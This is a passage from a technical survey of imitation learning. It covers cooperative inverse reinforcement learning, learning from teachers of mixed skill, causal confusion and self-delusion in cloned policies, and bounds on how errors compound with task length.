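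In the proof, the instructing pair still performs best. But on the recordings from Ho's coloured-tile experiment, the literal learner did slightly better than the instructing learner even with people who were trying to instruct, though the difference was not statistically significant. One reason is that people instruct inconsistently. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7% of people just doing the task, but the instructing model was the better fit for only 70.0% of those teaching. In simulation, this mixture lowered the instructing learner's accuracy to 90% and hardly affected the literal learner's, which explains only part of the gap with real people.

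A more accurate model of the teacher didn't help, although it is the obvious repair. A model can gain accuracy on details of behaviour that have no bearing on the goal, as Milli and Dragan show with a constructed case of nine demonstrations and two goals. One model makes the demonstrations four times as probable as the other does, yet it gives the nine true goals a joint probability of only 12.5%, against 14.8% for the other. (The paper's formula for the second figure has a wrong exponent, but its data give 14.8%, which supports the claim.)

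### Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning

One can derive a person's teaching style from what she and the robot both stand to gain, instead of choosing it in advance. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward, but only the human knows what it is. The robot tries to satisfy her preferences rather than acquire them as its own, so if she wants coffee, it should aim for her to have coffee.

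Their example is a small office-supplies workshop. The human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ lies between 0 and 1. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one item or 50 of each. Suppose $\theta = 0.49$, so she slightly prefers staples. If she considers only the value of her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. The robot concludes that $\theta$ is below a half, takes the middle of that range as its estimate, and makes 90 staples, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her items are worth only 1.00, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50, so she loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's.

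Making one of each yields 1 + 50 = 51 in total, and making two staples yields $92(1-\theta)$. These are equal at $\theta = 41/92$. By symmetry, making one of each and making two paperclips are equal at $\theta = 51/92$. Between those values, the best demonstration isn't the one an expert working alone would give, even though the robot in the example assumes the demonstrator is such an expert. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that designers should expect experienced users to depart from expert behaviour to teach.

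A further experiment used a grid, 500 randomly drawn reward functions and a simulated human. Expert demonstrations went straight to the best spot and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the grid. Demonstrations computed to be instructive also visited other good areas, and the robot did better on all three measures. It learned best when it assumed an intermediate amount of noise in the human's behaviour. If it assumed too much noise, it could learn nothing from her behaviour, and if it assumed too little, too many reward functions predicted the same path.

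Exact solutions take a lot of computation. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) reduced that computation exponentially and dropped the requirement that the human be rational, and teaching again emerged in the solutions. The harder problem is that an optimal pair of policies works as intended only if both players follow it. Engineers can program the robot's policy but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede, not the human's. If the robot follows its policy with someone who doesn't know hers, they form the pairing that Milli and Dragan rank last.

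### Teachers of unequal skill

Large datasets usually come from many people, and often nobody knows which of them were skilled. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a fraction $\alpha_i$ of each teacher $i$'s recorded actions comes from a good policy and the rest from a poor one. The method first trains a network to predict which teacher produced each action. If one teacher is good 90% of the time and another 10%, actions typical of the first are probably good and actions typical of the second are probably poor. The method then alternates between scoring actions and re-estimating each $\alpha_i$. Finally, the learner practises in the simulator with the score as its reward, while the scoring network continues to train.

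The names alone are not enough to tell which kind is good, because swapping "good" and "poor" throughout and replacing every $\alpha_i$ with $1-\alpha_i$ gives an equally good fit to the data. An expert has to judge at least one action to tell them apart, and the main experiments used five.

The tests used six simulated teachers. These are the average rewards on two walking tasks:

| Task and range of teachers' skill | Cloning all the data | Practice, imitating all the data | Pan and colleagues' method | Practice, imitating only the good actions |
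|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, 10–90% | 1,342 | 1,387 | 6,085 | 5,660 |
| Ant, 5–15% | 1,473 | 1,440 | 5,932 | 5,542 |
| HalfCheetah, 10–90% | 2,318 | 3,036 | 8,751 | 9,278 |
| HalfCheetah, 5–15% | 3,754 | 3,163 | 7,335 | 9,194 |

Cloning has no practice phase, so its column isn't a fair comparison, but the next column shows that practice alone didn't close the gap. The gain came from sorting the data. Cloning also scored higher with the weaker group of teachers on all four tasks in the paper, probably because that group was more consistent, with about 90% of its actions coming from a single policy.

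These are favourable conditions. All six teachers mixed the same two policies, whereas real novices are bad in different ways. The share of data that the method treats as good was also set to the true share, which nobody would know in practice. An earlier method that estimates each teacher's expertise without any practice by the learner did about as badly as cloning. So the results show that a learner can sort mixed data when the mixture is simple and a simulator is available. Learning only from strangers' recordings is a harder problem.

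### Whether a learner can surpass its teacher

A clone can outperform its teacher by leaving out her random slips. The Boltzmann teacher with $\beta = 1$ picks the better of two options 73% of the time. A perfect copy that samples from her probabilities does the same, but a copy that always takes her most probable action picks the better option every time. In models that generate text or moves, this is called *low-temperature sampling*, where temperature corresponds to $1/\beta$. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) reports that a model trained on transcripts of chess games sometimes played better than every player in its data when sampled at low temperature.

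In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identify two further routes and use made-up facts to study when each works. They first tested the removal of random errors, using 100 simulated experts who each knew 20% of the facts and had their own wrong answers for the rest. A language model trained on the experts' writing answered over 80% of questions correctly when it gave its most probable answer. About 20 experts agreed on the right answer to any one question, while the others gave many different wrong answers, so the right answer was the most common. When the model instead sampled answers in proportion to their probabilities, its accuracy stayed near 20%.

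If experts share a misconception, the most common answer is the misconception. The second route, selection, can still work, provided that people speak more often about what they know. For two experts $a$ and $b$, the condition is

$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[(r_a(x)-r_b(x))\,(g(a \mid x)-g(b \mid x))\big] > 0$$

where $r$ is how well each one answers question $x$ and $g$ is the probability that an answer to $x$ in the data came from her. The third route is to combine facts that no single expert holds together, which depends on the model having learned a structure common to all of them.

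None of these approaches removes an error that every teacher makes in the same situation. To correct it, the learner needs another source of information about what is good. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds reinforcement learning, on the grounds that an unverified assumption that the teacher is optimal limits the learner and that imperfect data are cheaper. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) rewards the learner for exploring, but notes that this works only where novelty helps with the task. It may suit a game that gives points for finding new rooms, but not a task such as carrying a tray of full glasses.

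### What to assume about an unfamiliar teacher

Cloning should produce a policy that is at best about as good as the teacher, apart from any improvement gained by leaving out her random mistakes. People who record demonstrations for cloning should do the task the way they want the robot to do it, without extra movements for emphasis.

For goal inference, the evidence favours assuming a literal, noisy teacher and choosing a low $\beta$. Underestimating her means the learner needs some extra demonstrations, while overestimating her can lead to confident mistakes. Estimating $\beta$ through a short calibration is better than guessing it; Ghosal and colleagues used five responses to each of four known goals. The learner should also keep several candidate goals open until it has seen a situation in which they call for different actions, and such situations are worth arranging deliberately. A low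 $\beta$ won't correct the inference if the teacher can see something the learner can't, or if she changes how she teaches halfway through.

With several teachers, the easiest precaution is to store who made each recording and have someone competent judge a handful of actions. Pan and colleagues' method requires both, and nobody can reliably work out afterwards who made each recording.

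## When the teacher sees or remembers more than the learner

A driver who brakes at a junction may have heard a horn that the recording doesn't contain. She may be at a stop sign, counting to three before she moves off. Or she may be braking for a pedestrian in plain view, while the learner learns to predict braking from the brake light on the dashboard. The recorded action is sensible in each case, but a policy can predict such actions well and still drive badly. More data, a longer memory and fewer inputs each help in some of these cases and do nothing, or harm, in others.

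### Hidden causes and hidden clocks

*Privileged information* is anything that affects the teacher's action but never reaches the learner. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (2022) gives the example of a car horn, which is missing from purely visual driving data. Suppose that, in situations that look identical, the driver pulls aside whenever someone honks, which is 30% of the time. Given unlimited data, a clone that samples from her recorded behaviour will also pull aside 30% of the time, whether or not anyone honks. It will match her action in only 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of cases. A clone that always takes her most common action will match her in 70% of cases, but it will never pull aside.

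Some hidden influences are harmless. If a song on the radio makes the teacher change lanes a second earlier, and both moments are safe, the learner can safely copy the mixture of earlier and later lane changes. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient criterion for when cloning can work. Applying it requires a *causal diagram*, a drawing with an arrow from each cause to its effects. Roughly, the learner has enough inputs if, given those inputs, anything else that influences the teacher affects the outcome only through her action, which is true of the song but not of the horn.

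Engineers sometimes give the teacher more information than the learner on purpose. They train a teacher in simulation with access to everything, then have it supervise a learner that has only the robot's sensors. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) points out that this has worked for driving and for walking robots, so a learner can sometimes succeed without the missing information.

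A teacher is *Markovian* if her action depends only on the current situation as the learner observes it. The driver who counts to three is *non-Markovian*, because her action also depends on what came before. Suppose the car makes ten decisions a second and she always drives off on the 30th step after stopping. If nothing moves, all 30 images look the same. A clone that sees one image at a time can learn only that she drives off in one such image out of 30. If it drives off with that probability at each step, its average wait is the correct three seconds, but it leaves within the first second 29% of the time and is still stopped after six seconds 13% of the time. Always taking the most probable action lets a clone outdo a teacher who makes random slips, but here it means the clone never leaves. More recordings would only make its estimate of the 1/30 more exact.

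Whether a teacher counts as Markovian depends on the learner's inputs. If the learner had a timer, the driver at the stop sign would be Markovian. Spencer and colleagues note that people at a yellow light may go by its timing or by their own previous action, and that a policy often needs to know its past actions to act smoothly. Some robot policies can get through a short pause by committing to several future actions at once. The more obvious fix is to give the learner earlier images and actions as well, but this often introduces a misleading cue.

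### Why the car keeps braking

Suppose a log of 1,000 driving decisions contains ten separate periods of braking, each 20 steps long. The learner receives the camera image and the driver's previous action. Repeating the previous action is wrong only when the driver starts or stops braking, which happens 20 times, so this rule scores 98% without using the image. If a policy that reads the road from the image would score 95% with the available data, training favours repeating the previous action. Held-out logs contain similarly long stretches of braking, so the test score is also about 98%.

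When the learner drives, the previous action is its own. If it has learned to repeat that action, it drives through a red light because it was already moving. If it also always takes the most probable action, it never releases the brake once a shadow has caused it to brake.

A policy that samples from the recorded frequencies stops braking with probability 1/20 at each step and starts with probability 10/800. It therefore brakes about 20% of the time, in stretches that average 20 steps, just as the driver did, but its braking has nothing to do with the traffic.

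In the log, the previous action predicted the current one largely because the same red light caused both. The learner has picked up this correlation, but its actions no longer depend on the light. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the *copycat problem*. Swamy and colleagues call it *latching* and list earlier reports of it with steering, braking and acceleration.

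### Causal confusion, and the dispute over it

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) opens with the example of a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network whose input includes the dashboard can fit the data by braking whenever the light is on. If the dashboard is masked, the network has to learn to brake for the pedestrian instead. De Haan and colleagues use the term *causal misidentification* for failures that occur because a policy has learned the wrong causes of the teacher's actions. They attribute the correlation between the light and braking to the previous situation and action, which influence both the current image and the current action. When the learner acts, the previous actions are its own and this correlation breaks down, but the pedestrian is still the reason to brake.

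They tested this by adding the previous action to the inputs of five simulated tasks. In two control problems it was an extra number, and in three Atari games it was a small symbol drawn on the screen. The networks and demonstrations were the same with and without the addition, and all policies reached almost zero error on held-out data. The policies with the extra input either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it or never did. In Pong, the extra input lowered both the held-out error and the game score.

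De Haan and colleagues also reproduce results that Wang and colleagues obtained in a realistic driving game:

| Policy's inputs | Prediction error on held-out data (perplexity) | Distance | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead images and the car's past positions | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Overhead images alone | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with the history made better predictions but drove worse. The numbers of interventions and collisions varied a lot, so the distance is more convincing evidence.

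Their remedy is to find out by experiment which inputs matter. During training, a random mask hides some inputs and marks which ones are missing, so one network learns a policy for every subset. With $n$ inputs there are $2^n$ subsets. They then search for the best subset either by running the policies and comparing their total rewards, or by asking the teacher to label situations on which the policies disagree. This found the true causes on the two control problems, and running the policies took only tens of attempts. Asking the teacher took far fewer labels than DAgger, which needed hundreds on one problem and tens of thousands on the other. On the Atari games, asking the teacher didn't work. The method also needs a reward or a teacher who can answer questions, and inputs that each stand for one thing. When de Haan and colleagues scrambled the three inputs of one control problem together,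 the reward after 20 questions to the teacher fell from −140 to −165.

Spencer and colleagues object to the diagnosis. A *confounder* is usually an unobserved common cause, and in these experiments every variable was recorded. Let $P(a \mid \text{do}(s))$ be the probability that the teacher takes action $a$ when an experimenter puts her in situation $s$, and $P(a \mid s)$ the probability that she takes it when she is merely found there. Confounding means that the two differ, and Spencer and colleagues found no difference. If everything is observed and the data are unlimited and include every kind of situation, behaviour cloning converges on the teacher's policy however many inputs it has. They therefore attribute the failures to covariate shift, made worse by too little data or by a network that can't represent the teacher's policy. They also report that repeating such experiments with stronger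 optimisation and different networks gave reasonable results.

In the braking log, only the 20 steps at which she starts or stops braking distinguish "she brakes because of the road" from "she brakes because she was braking". A million steps would contain 20,000 such moments, and a flexible enough network could learn from them. The reply therefore seems right for these experiments, but it requires the data to cover every situation. That condition, which is also central to how Spencer and colleagues grade problems by difficulty, is demanding. A competent driver never sits on an empty road with the brakes on, so no log of her driving, however long, shows how to get out of that position. De Haan and colleagues' practical warning that an extra input can make a policy worse, and that held-out data won't reveal it, applies under either diagnosis.

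Both sides agree that causes really hidden from the learner are a problem. Spencer and colleagues concede that an unobserved confounder would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data. A misleading cue is harmless as long as it stays linked to the real cause. *CIVIL* (2025) describes a robot that learns to make coffee with the cup always next to a bowl, and so finds the cup by looking at the bowl. The robot will manage if the cup is also always next to the bowl when the robot is put to use.

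Goal inference has the same weakness. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a study of three robot tasks in which reward functions learned from people's preferences relied on misleading cues, even with many comparisons. Input from people who were trying to teach made learning more efficient but didn't prevent this reliance on misleading cues.

### Two boxes and a self-delusion

A hidden cause creates a different problem when the learner uses its own past actions as evidence. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) explain this in *Shaking the foundations* with an example of two boxes. One holds a prize and the other a frog, and each box is equally likely to hold the prize. The teacher knows where the prize is and always opens that box. The records show which box she opened and what was in it, but not what she knew beforehand.

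A *sequence model* is a model trained to predict each item in a record from the items before it. Trained on these records, it correctly learns that she opens each box half the time and that a prize always follows. Now the model has to play. It samples an action from its own prediction and opens box 1. Let $\theta$ be the box with the prize and $a$ the box opened. If the model treats its choice like any other entry in the records, Bayes' rule gives

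$$P(\theta=1 \mid a=1) = \frac{P(a=1 \mid \theta=1)\,P(\theta=1)}{\sum_{\theta'} P(a=1 \mid \theta')\,P(\theta')} = \frac{1 \times \tfrac12}{1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12} = 1$$

so the model predicts a prize with certainty. It would have done the same with box 2. The calculation is correct for the teacher, whose choice reveals what she knows. The model chose without knowing anything, so its choice reveals nothing.

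The correct calculation treats the action as an *intervention*, in the statistical sense of something set from outside, not a takeover by the teacher. Setting $a=1$ cuts the link from $\theta$ to $a$, so the odds on the box stay where they were, $P(\theta=1 \mid \text{do}(a=1)) = \tfrac12$, and

$$P(\text{prize} \mid \text{do}(a=1)) = \sum_{\theta} P(\text{prize} \mid \theta, a=1)\,P(\theta) = 1 \times \tfrac12 + 0 \times \tfrac12 = \tfrac12.$$

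Ortega and colleagues call the first answer a *self-delusion*. Unlike the copycat problem as Spencer and colleagues explain it, this error remains even with unlimited data and a perfect model, because the model already predicts the teacher exactly.

Over repeated choices, the delusion can outweigh the evidence against it. Ortega and colleagues used a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The teacher pulls the best arm 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Write $o$ for the result of a pull. The two ways of updating differ by one factor:

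$$P(\theta \mid a,o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(a \mid \theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a), \qquad P(\theta \mid \text{do}(a),o) \propto P(\theta)\,P(o \mid \theta,a).$$

Suppose the learner first pulls arm 3 and loses. With the extra factor, arm 3 gets a weight of 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15 and each of the other arms gets 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that arm 3 is the best one rises from 1/5 to 0.15/0.45 = 1/3, even though the pull lost. Without the factor, the probability falls to 0.25/3.25, or about 8%.

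The paper shows three runs of 20 pulls for each method. With the extra factor, the learner settled mainly on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled arm 3 nineteen times and won five times. Without the factor, it ended mostly on the best arm in all three runs. These runs serve more as illustrations than as measurements, because even a learner certain that arm 3 is best should pull another arm 40% of the time, as the teacher does.

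When a language model learns from people's writing, the hidden fact is whatever the writer knew. Suppose the model guesses that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers. Its later answers then build on the guess as if it came from someone who had read the menu. If such text ends up in the next training set, it reinforces the error. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when observations reveal the hidden fact, as a photograph of the menu would.

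### Separate signals for actions and observations

To fix this, Ortega and colleagues propose training the model differently on observations and actions. For observations, the model predicts what comes next, and the penalty depends on what actually came. For actions, the model predicts the teacher's choice and then makes its own, which is executed. The teacher, who knows the hidden fact, says what she would have done, and the penalty is $-\log$ of the probability the model gave to her action. They call this *counterfactual teaching* because the penalty depends on an action that may not have happened.

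In the two-box game, the model now opens the wrong box in half of its training games and finds a frog. Fitting those results gives the correct probability of ½. If the model is flexible enough, the method yields a policy that treats its past actions as interventions, without anyone writing down the causal calculation.

The teacher labels the learner's own attempts, as in DAgger, but for a different reason. DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the teacher. But if the learner can't see what causes the teacher's actions, it needs these labels no matter how accurate its predictions are.

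If the teacher opened box 2 in a recorded game and the learner picks box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have happened. A recording in which she opened box 1 doesn't help, because in that game the prize was in box 1. Even a dataset containing every possible sequence has this problem. Ortega and colleagues describe learning a policy from such recordings as an open problem that needs assumptions about what is hidden.

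### When a longer history helps

Sometimes the learner can work out the hidden fact as it goes along. A robot that doesn't know how heavy its load is may find out from its first few movements. Swamy and colleagues study cases where the hidden fact stays fixed for a whole attempt and the history eventually reveals it. They prove that a learner trained on its own attempts can then match the teacher's average performance over a long enough run, provided that early mistakes are recoverable and that its policies can represent what the history reveals. A mistake can't be recovered from in the two-box game, which allows a single try, but it can be with the five-armed machine, which allows endless retries. The guarantee for cloning is much weaker because it adds up all the early errors, and in some problems all of them do lower the learner's performance.

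They also ran a five-armed machine with feedback of "right" or "wrong" that was sometimes false. The learner trained on its own choices matched the teacher wherever the feedback carried any information, while the cloned learner succeeded or failed abruptly as the settings changed. The two update formulas explain why. If the teacher is right 90% of the time, she pulls each wrong arm 2.5% of the time, so one pull by the cloned learner multiplies its odds on the chosen arm, relative to the true one, by 0.9/0.025 = 36. If the feedback is false 1% of the time, a "wrong" divides those odds by 99, and the learner tries another arm. If the feedback is false 5% of the time, a "wrong" divides them by only 19, so the odds on the bad arm nearly double with each failure. A less reliable teacher makes the clone safer. If she is right 60% of the time, the factor of 36 falls to 6, and even feedback that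 is false 5% of the time is enough to move the clone off a bad arm.

Tests with simulated running robots gave similar results. The teacher knew the target speed, while the learner saw only whether it was running faster or slower than that. Adding the last five steps to a cloned policy's inputs lowered its average reward. With DAgger, the same addition caused no sharp drop and eventually improved the predictions. Each method had only four training runs.

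The copycat paper's method uses history without interaction by building in the knowledge that the previous action is the misleading input. Swamy and colleagues prove that interaction is necessary in general, so they doubt that such methods can have strong guarantees. For a teacher who only counts to three, where nothing is hidden and the past images are recorded, history can be enough without interaction, as long as the learner uses it to measure the wait.

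### Teachers who have to look first

Suppose a player may shake a box before opening it, and the box with the prize rattles. The informed teacher already knows where the prize is, so she never shakes a box in the recordings. If she labels the learner's own attempts, she always tells it to open the correct box. With counterfactual teaching, the learner would get the right odds but still open a box at random.

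Zisselman, Mutti and colleagues (2025), in *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better*, instead hide some of the task's information from the teacher, so that she has to explore and the recordings include her exploration. In tests on video games and on real robots inserting pegs, clones of "blindfolded" teachers did better on unseen tasks than clones of fully informed ones. In their theory, the error on new tasks scales with $\sqrt{I/m}$, where $I$ is the amount of task information the teacher has and $m$ is the number of demonstrated tasks, so cutting her information to a quarter reduces the error as much as demonstrating four times as many tasks.

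Blindfolding the teacher makes sense when the learner will lack the same information and looking for it is practical. If nobody may touch a box before choosing, the learner's chance of success can't exceed ½. If the learner will have the information when it acts, blindfolding the teacher probably just slows her down.

### Causal imitation in 2025 and 2026

When the teacher is no longer available, researchers have to replace her answers with assumptions. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate causes that the teacher sees from noise that nobody sees. In their example, airline staff set profit margins with the season in mind, while fluctuating operating costs push the actual prices up and down. The recorded action is

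$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $\pi_E$ is the teacher's policy, $u^o_t$ is what she knows and the data omit, and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is the noise. Cloning from the history picks up part of the noise along with her decision, because the noise has also left traces in recent situations.

Their solution relies on the noise dying out after $k$ steps. History from before then, $h_{t-k}$, can't contain the current noise but still says something about the current situation, which makes it what statisticians call an *instrument*. The learner looks for a policy $\pi_h$ whose errors average zero given that older history:

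$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0.$$

In practice, one model learns to continue the history for $k$ steps, and the policy then trains on those continuations. With 40 recorded runs of 500 steps, this method beat the alternatives on simulated ticket pricing and on three simulated robots. On ticket pricing, cloning did little better than random actions, whether or not it was given the history. The method's advantage shrank as $k$ rose from 1 to 20, because older history is less informative about the present. The method requires that the noise be additive in the action, and it needs a value for $k$, which generally can't be checked from the data. *Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables* (2025) also uses instruments, and allows a hidden cause to influence any number of consecutive actions, whereas standard benchmarks assume two.

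Tagor, Li and Bareinboim (2026), in *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning*, work on much longer tasks. A simulated four-legged robot crosses a maze in a wind that nobody records. The teacher knows which way the robot is facing. The learner has only a compass, which the wind disturbs. A clone that uses the compass learns that certain readings go with certain turns, and when the wind changes it turns into walls. In a second set of mazes, a humanoid walks through earth tremors with a vibration sensor that misleads in the same way. The causal methods use a diagram to leave out the misleading sensor, and two of them also practise in the simulator. These are the success rates after the wind or tremors have changed:

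| Maze | Teacher | Plain cloning | Causal cloning | Causal SQIL (with practice) | Causal IQ-Learn (with practice) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged, medium | 87.6% | 0.0% | 77.9% | 90.7% | 84.3% |
| Four-legged, large | 55.9% | 0.0% | 39.8% | 45.0% | 58.9% |
| Humanoid, medium | 33.8% | 5.4% | 10.4% | 24.7% | 19.1% |
| Humanoid, large | 7.0% | 5.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

On the four-legged robot, dropping one sensor raised performance in the medium maze from failure to nearly the teacher's level. Errors still compounded. Causal cloning reached 89% of the teacher's success rate in the first maze, 71% in the second and 31% in the third. The third figure is weak evidence, because the teacher rarely finished that maze and the learners' success rates are uncertain by two or three percentage points. Policies whose inputs included one to ten recent steps did best, and most did much worse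 with none, so history isn't always harmful once the misleading sensor is removed.

When the wind was the same as it had been for the teacher, policies with the compass scored about as well as those without it, and sometimes better. Tagor and colleagues conclude that confounding can't be diagnosed during training. This seems right for any test that keeps the teacher's conditions, but a trial run in a different wind would have exposed the problem.

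The method also needs a correct causal diagram, which the researchers had because they built the mazes. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) tries to avoid needing a diagram by learning which image features matter while the policy trains. It reports that the resulting policy generalises better than the same kind of policy trained without that step. But its encoder turns each image into 153,600 numbers (512 × 15 × 20), far too many for a search to try every subset.

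## How errors grow with the length of the task

Even without the misleading compass, the cloned robot in those windy mazes fell further behind its teacher as the mazes got larger. Some decline is expected because a longer task has more steps where something can go wrong. Researchers disagree about how fast the total cost rises with the horizon $T$. The answer largely determines whether a team can rely on recordings alone.

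### The quadratic bound

Suppose the teacher always takes the same action in the same situation, and a cloned policy disagrees with her in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the situations she visits. Imagine that both start from the same place and meet the same luck, so that a gust of wind hits both cars. As long as they have chosen the same actions, they are in the same situation. Let $e_t$ be the probability of a disagreement at step $t$ of the teacher's run, so that the $e_t$ average to $\varepsilon$. The probability that the two have parted by step $t$ is at most $e_1 + \dots + e_t$, which is at most $T\varepsilon$. The recordings don't show how the learner behaves after that, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at every remaining step. Adding up the steps gives

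$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{t} e_i \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon.$$

Ross and colleagues credit this bound to an earlier paper by Ross and Bagnell, and point to examples in which the cost really does grow this way. The simplest is a task with no recovery, where every step from the first error on costs 1. If errors are independent, the expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right].$$

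For $\varepsilon = 0.001$, this compares with a forgiving task, where each error costs one step, as follows:

| Horizon | Each error costs one step | Every step after the first error is lost | The bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 368 | 1,000 |

A tenfold increase in length multiplies the cost by 10 in the forgiving task and by 75 in the unforgiving one. At 1,000 steps, 63% of runs contain an error, and the bound equals the largest possible cost, so it no longer rules anything out.

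Ross and colleagues also cite Kääriäinen's sequence predictor, which trains with the correct previous output as its input but afterwards has to use its own. The formula they give for its errors fits a series of yes-or-no outputs in which one slip reverses everything that follows, until a second slip reverses it back. With the same $\varepsilon$, the predictor makes an average of 4.7 mistakes over 100 steps and 284 over 1,000. Recoveries hardly help at first because a second slip is as rare as the first.

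### Recoverability

A better bound requires information about what happens after a mistake. *Recoverability*, $u$, is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher acts from then on. A small $u$ means the teacher can recover from the mistake quickly.

To use it, compare a series of mixed runs in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the teacher finishes. With $t = 0$ the teacher does everything, and with $t = T$ the learner does. Two neighbouring runs in this series differ only in who acts at step $t$. If the learner and the teacher would choose the same action there, the expected costs are equal. If not, they differ by at most $u$. Let $\varepsilon'$ be the learner's rate of disagreement in the situations that it reaches itself. Adding up the $T$ differences gives

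$$J(\pi) - J(\pi^*) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[J(\pi_{1:t}) - J(\pi_{1:t-1})\right] \le uT\varepsilon'$$

where $\pi_{1:t}$ is the run that the teacher takes over after step $t$.

In the earlier one-minute drive, $T = 600$, and we assume $\varepsilon' = 0.001$. On a wide road, the teacher might need two seconds, or 20 steps, to get back into the lane after a bad action. Then $u$ is about 20, and the extra cost is at most 20 × 600 × 0.001 = 12. On a mountain road with no barrier, one bad action can send the car over the edge, and the teacher can't recover. The car then fails at every remaining step, so $u$ is about as large as $T$ and the bound is again 600² × 0.001 = 360. Better training data can lower $\varepsilon'$ but not $u$, which depends on the task and the teacher.

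If the cost counts only disagreements with the teacher, $u$ can never exceed 1, because one wrong action adds one disagreement and the teacher adds none when she acts afterwards. This cost ignores how much harm a mistake does, so driving off the mountain counts as one mistake. Claims that errors grow only linearly often rely on this cost, as Spencer and colleagues acknowledge for their own bounds.

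The two error rates are also easy to confuse. A team can measure $\varepsilon$ on held-out recordings, but measuring $\varepsilon'$ requires the learner to act and someone to say what the teacher would have done. For the policies that repeat their previous action, $\varepsilon$ can be tiny while $\varepsilon'$ is huge. Spencer and colleagues restate the quadratic bound with $\varepsilon'$ in place of $\varepsilon$. That version is also true, since $u$ is never more than $T$, but it is a different result and cannot be applied to a policy when only its held-out error is known. The second bound became the argument for methods such as DAgger, which train on the situations the learner itself reaches.

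### Counting bad runs instead of bad steps

A policy with an error rate of 0.1% can make about one wrong step in each run of 1,000 steps, or it can get every step wrong in one run out of 1,000 and make no errors in the rest. In the task with no recovery, the expected cost is 368 for the first policy and 1 for the second. The quadratic bound is the same for both because it uses only the error rate averaged over steps.

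Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, instead bound the proportion of runs that contain any disagreement at all. Their learner is ordinary behaviour cloning with the negative-logarithm penalty, known as the *logarithmic loss*. With $n$ recordings, it picks

$$\hat\pi = \arg\min_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log\frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)}.$$

The probability of a whole recording is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. The world's part is the same for every candidate policy. Minimising this sum therefore selects the policy under which the complete recordings were most probable, and a standard result about such estimates applies to whole runs. Let $N$ be the number of policies the learner can choose from, and suppose that the teacher's is among them, so the problem is *realizable*. Then, with probability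 at least $1-\delta$,

$$D^2 \le \frac{2\log(N/\delta)}{n}$$

where $D$ is the Hellinger distance between the learner's runs and the teacher's, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that is zero when they are identical. The horizon doesn't appear.

Getting from there to performance takes three steps, for a teacher who doesn't act at random. Write $\rho$ for the probability that the learner would disagree with the teacher at least once during a run that she drives. If the total reward always lies between 0 and $R$, a run without disagreements loses nothing and any other run loses at most $R$, so the expected loss is at most $R\rho$. The second step is that $\rho$ has the same value when the learner drives. Until the first disagreement both are in the same situations, so it makes no difference who is in control. This is where the argument avoids compounding error,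 since it passes from the teacher's situations to the learner's without multiplying by $T$. Finally, $\rho$ is at most $4D^2$. Together these give

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\log(2N/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for total reward, and the left-hand side is the *regret*, the reward lost by using the learner in place of the teacher. With a million candidate policies, 1,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the regret is at most 14% of $R$, whether a run has 100 steps or 10,000.

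If a robot earns one point for getting a cup onto the shelf, $R$ is 1 and the guarantee doesn't depend on the horizon. If it can earn up to a point at every step, $R$ equals $T$ and the regret can grow linearly with $T$. The result also assumes that the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as when one network drives for the whole minute. If each step had its own policy, each would have to be learned separately, and $\log N$ would grow in proportion to $T$.

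Foster and colleagues give the following rates for cloning with the logarithmic loss. They omit constants and, for random teachers, logarithmic factors. $N_1$ is the largest number of candidates for any single step.

| Teacher | Reward | Parameters | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | Total at most $R$ | Shared across steps | $R\log N/n$ |
| Deterministic | Up to 1 per step | Shared | $T\log N/n$ |
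| Deterministic | Total at most $R$ | Separate for each step | $TR\log N_1/n$ |
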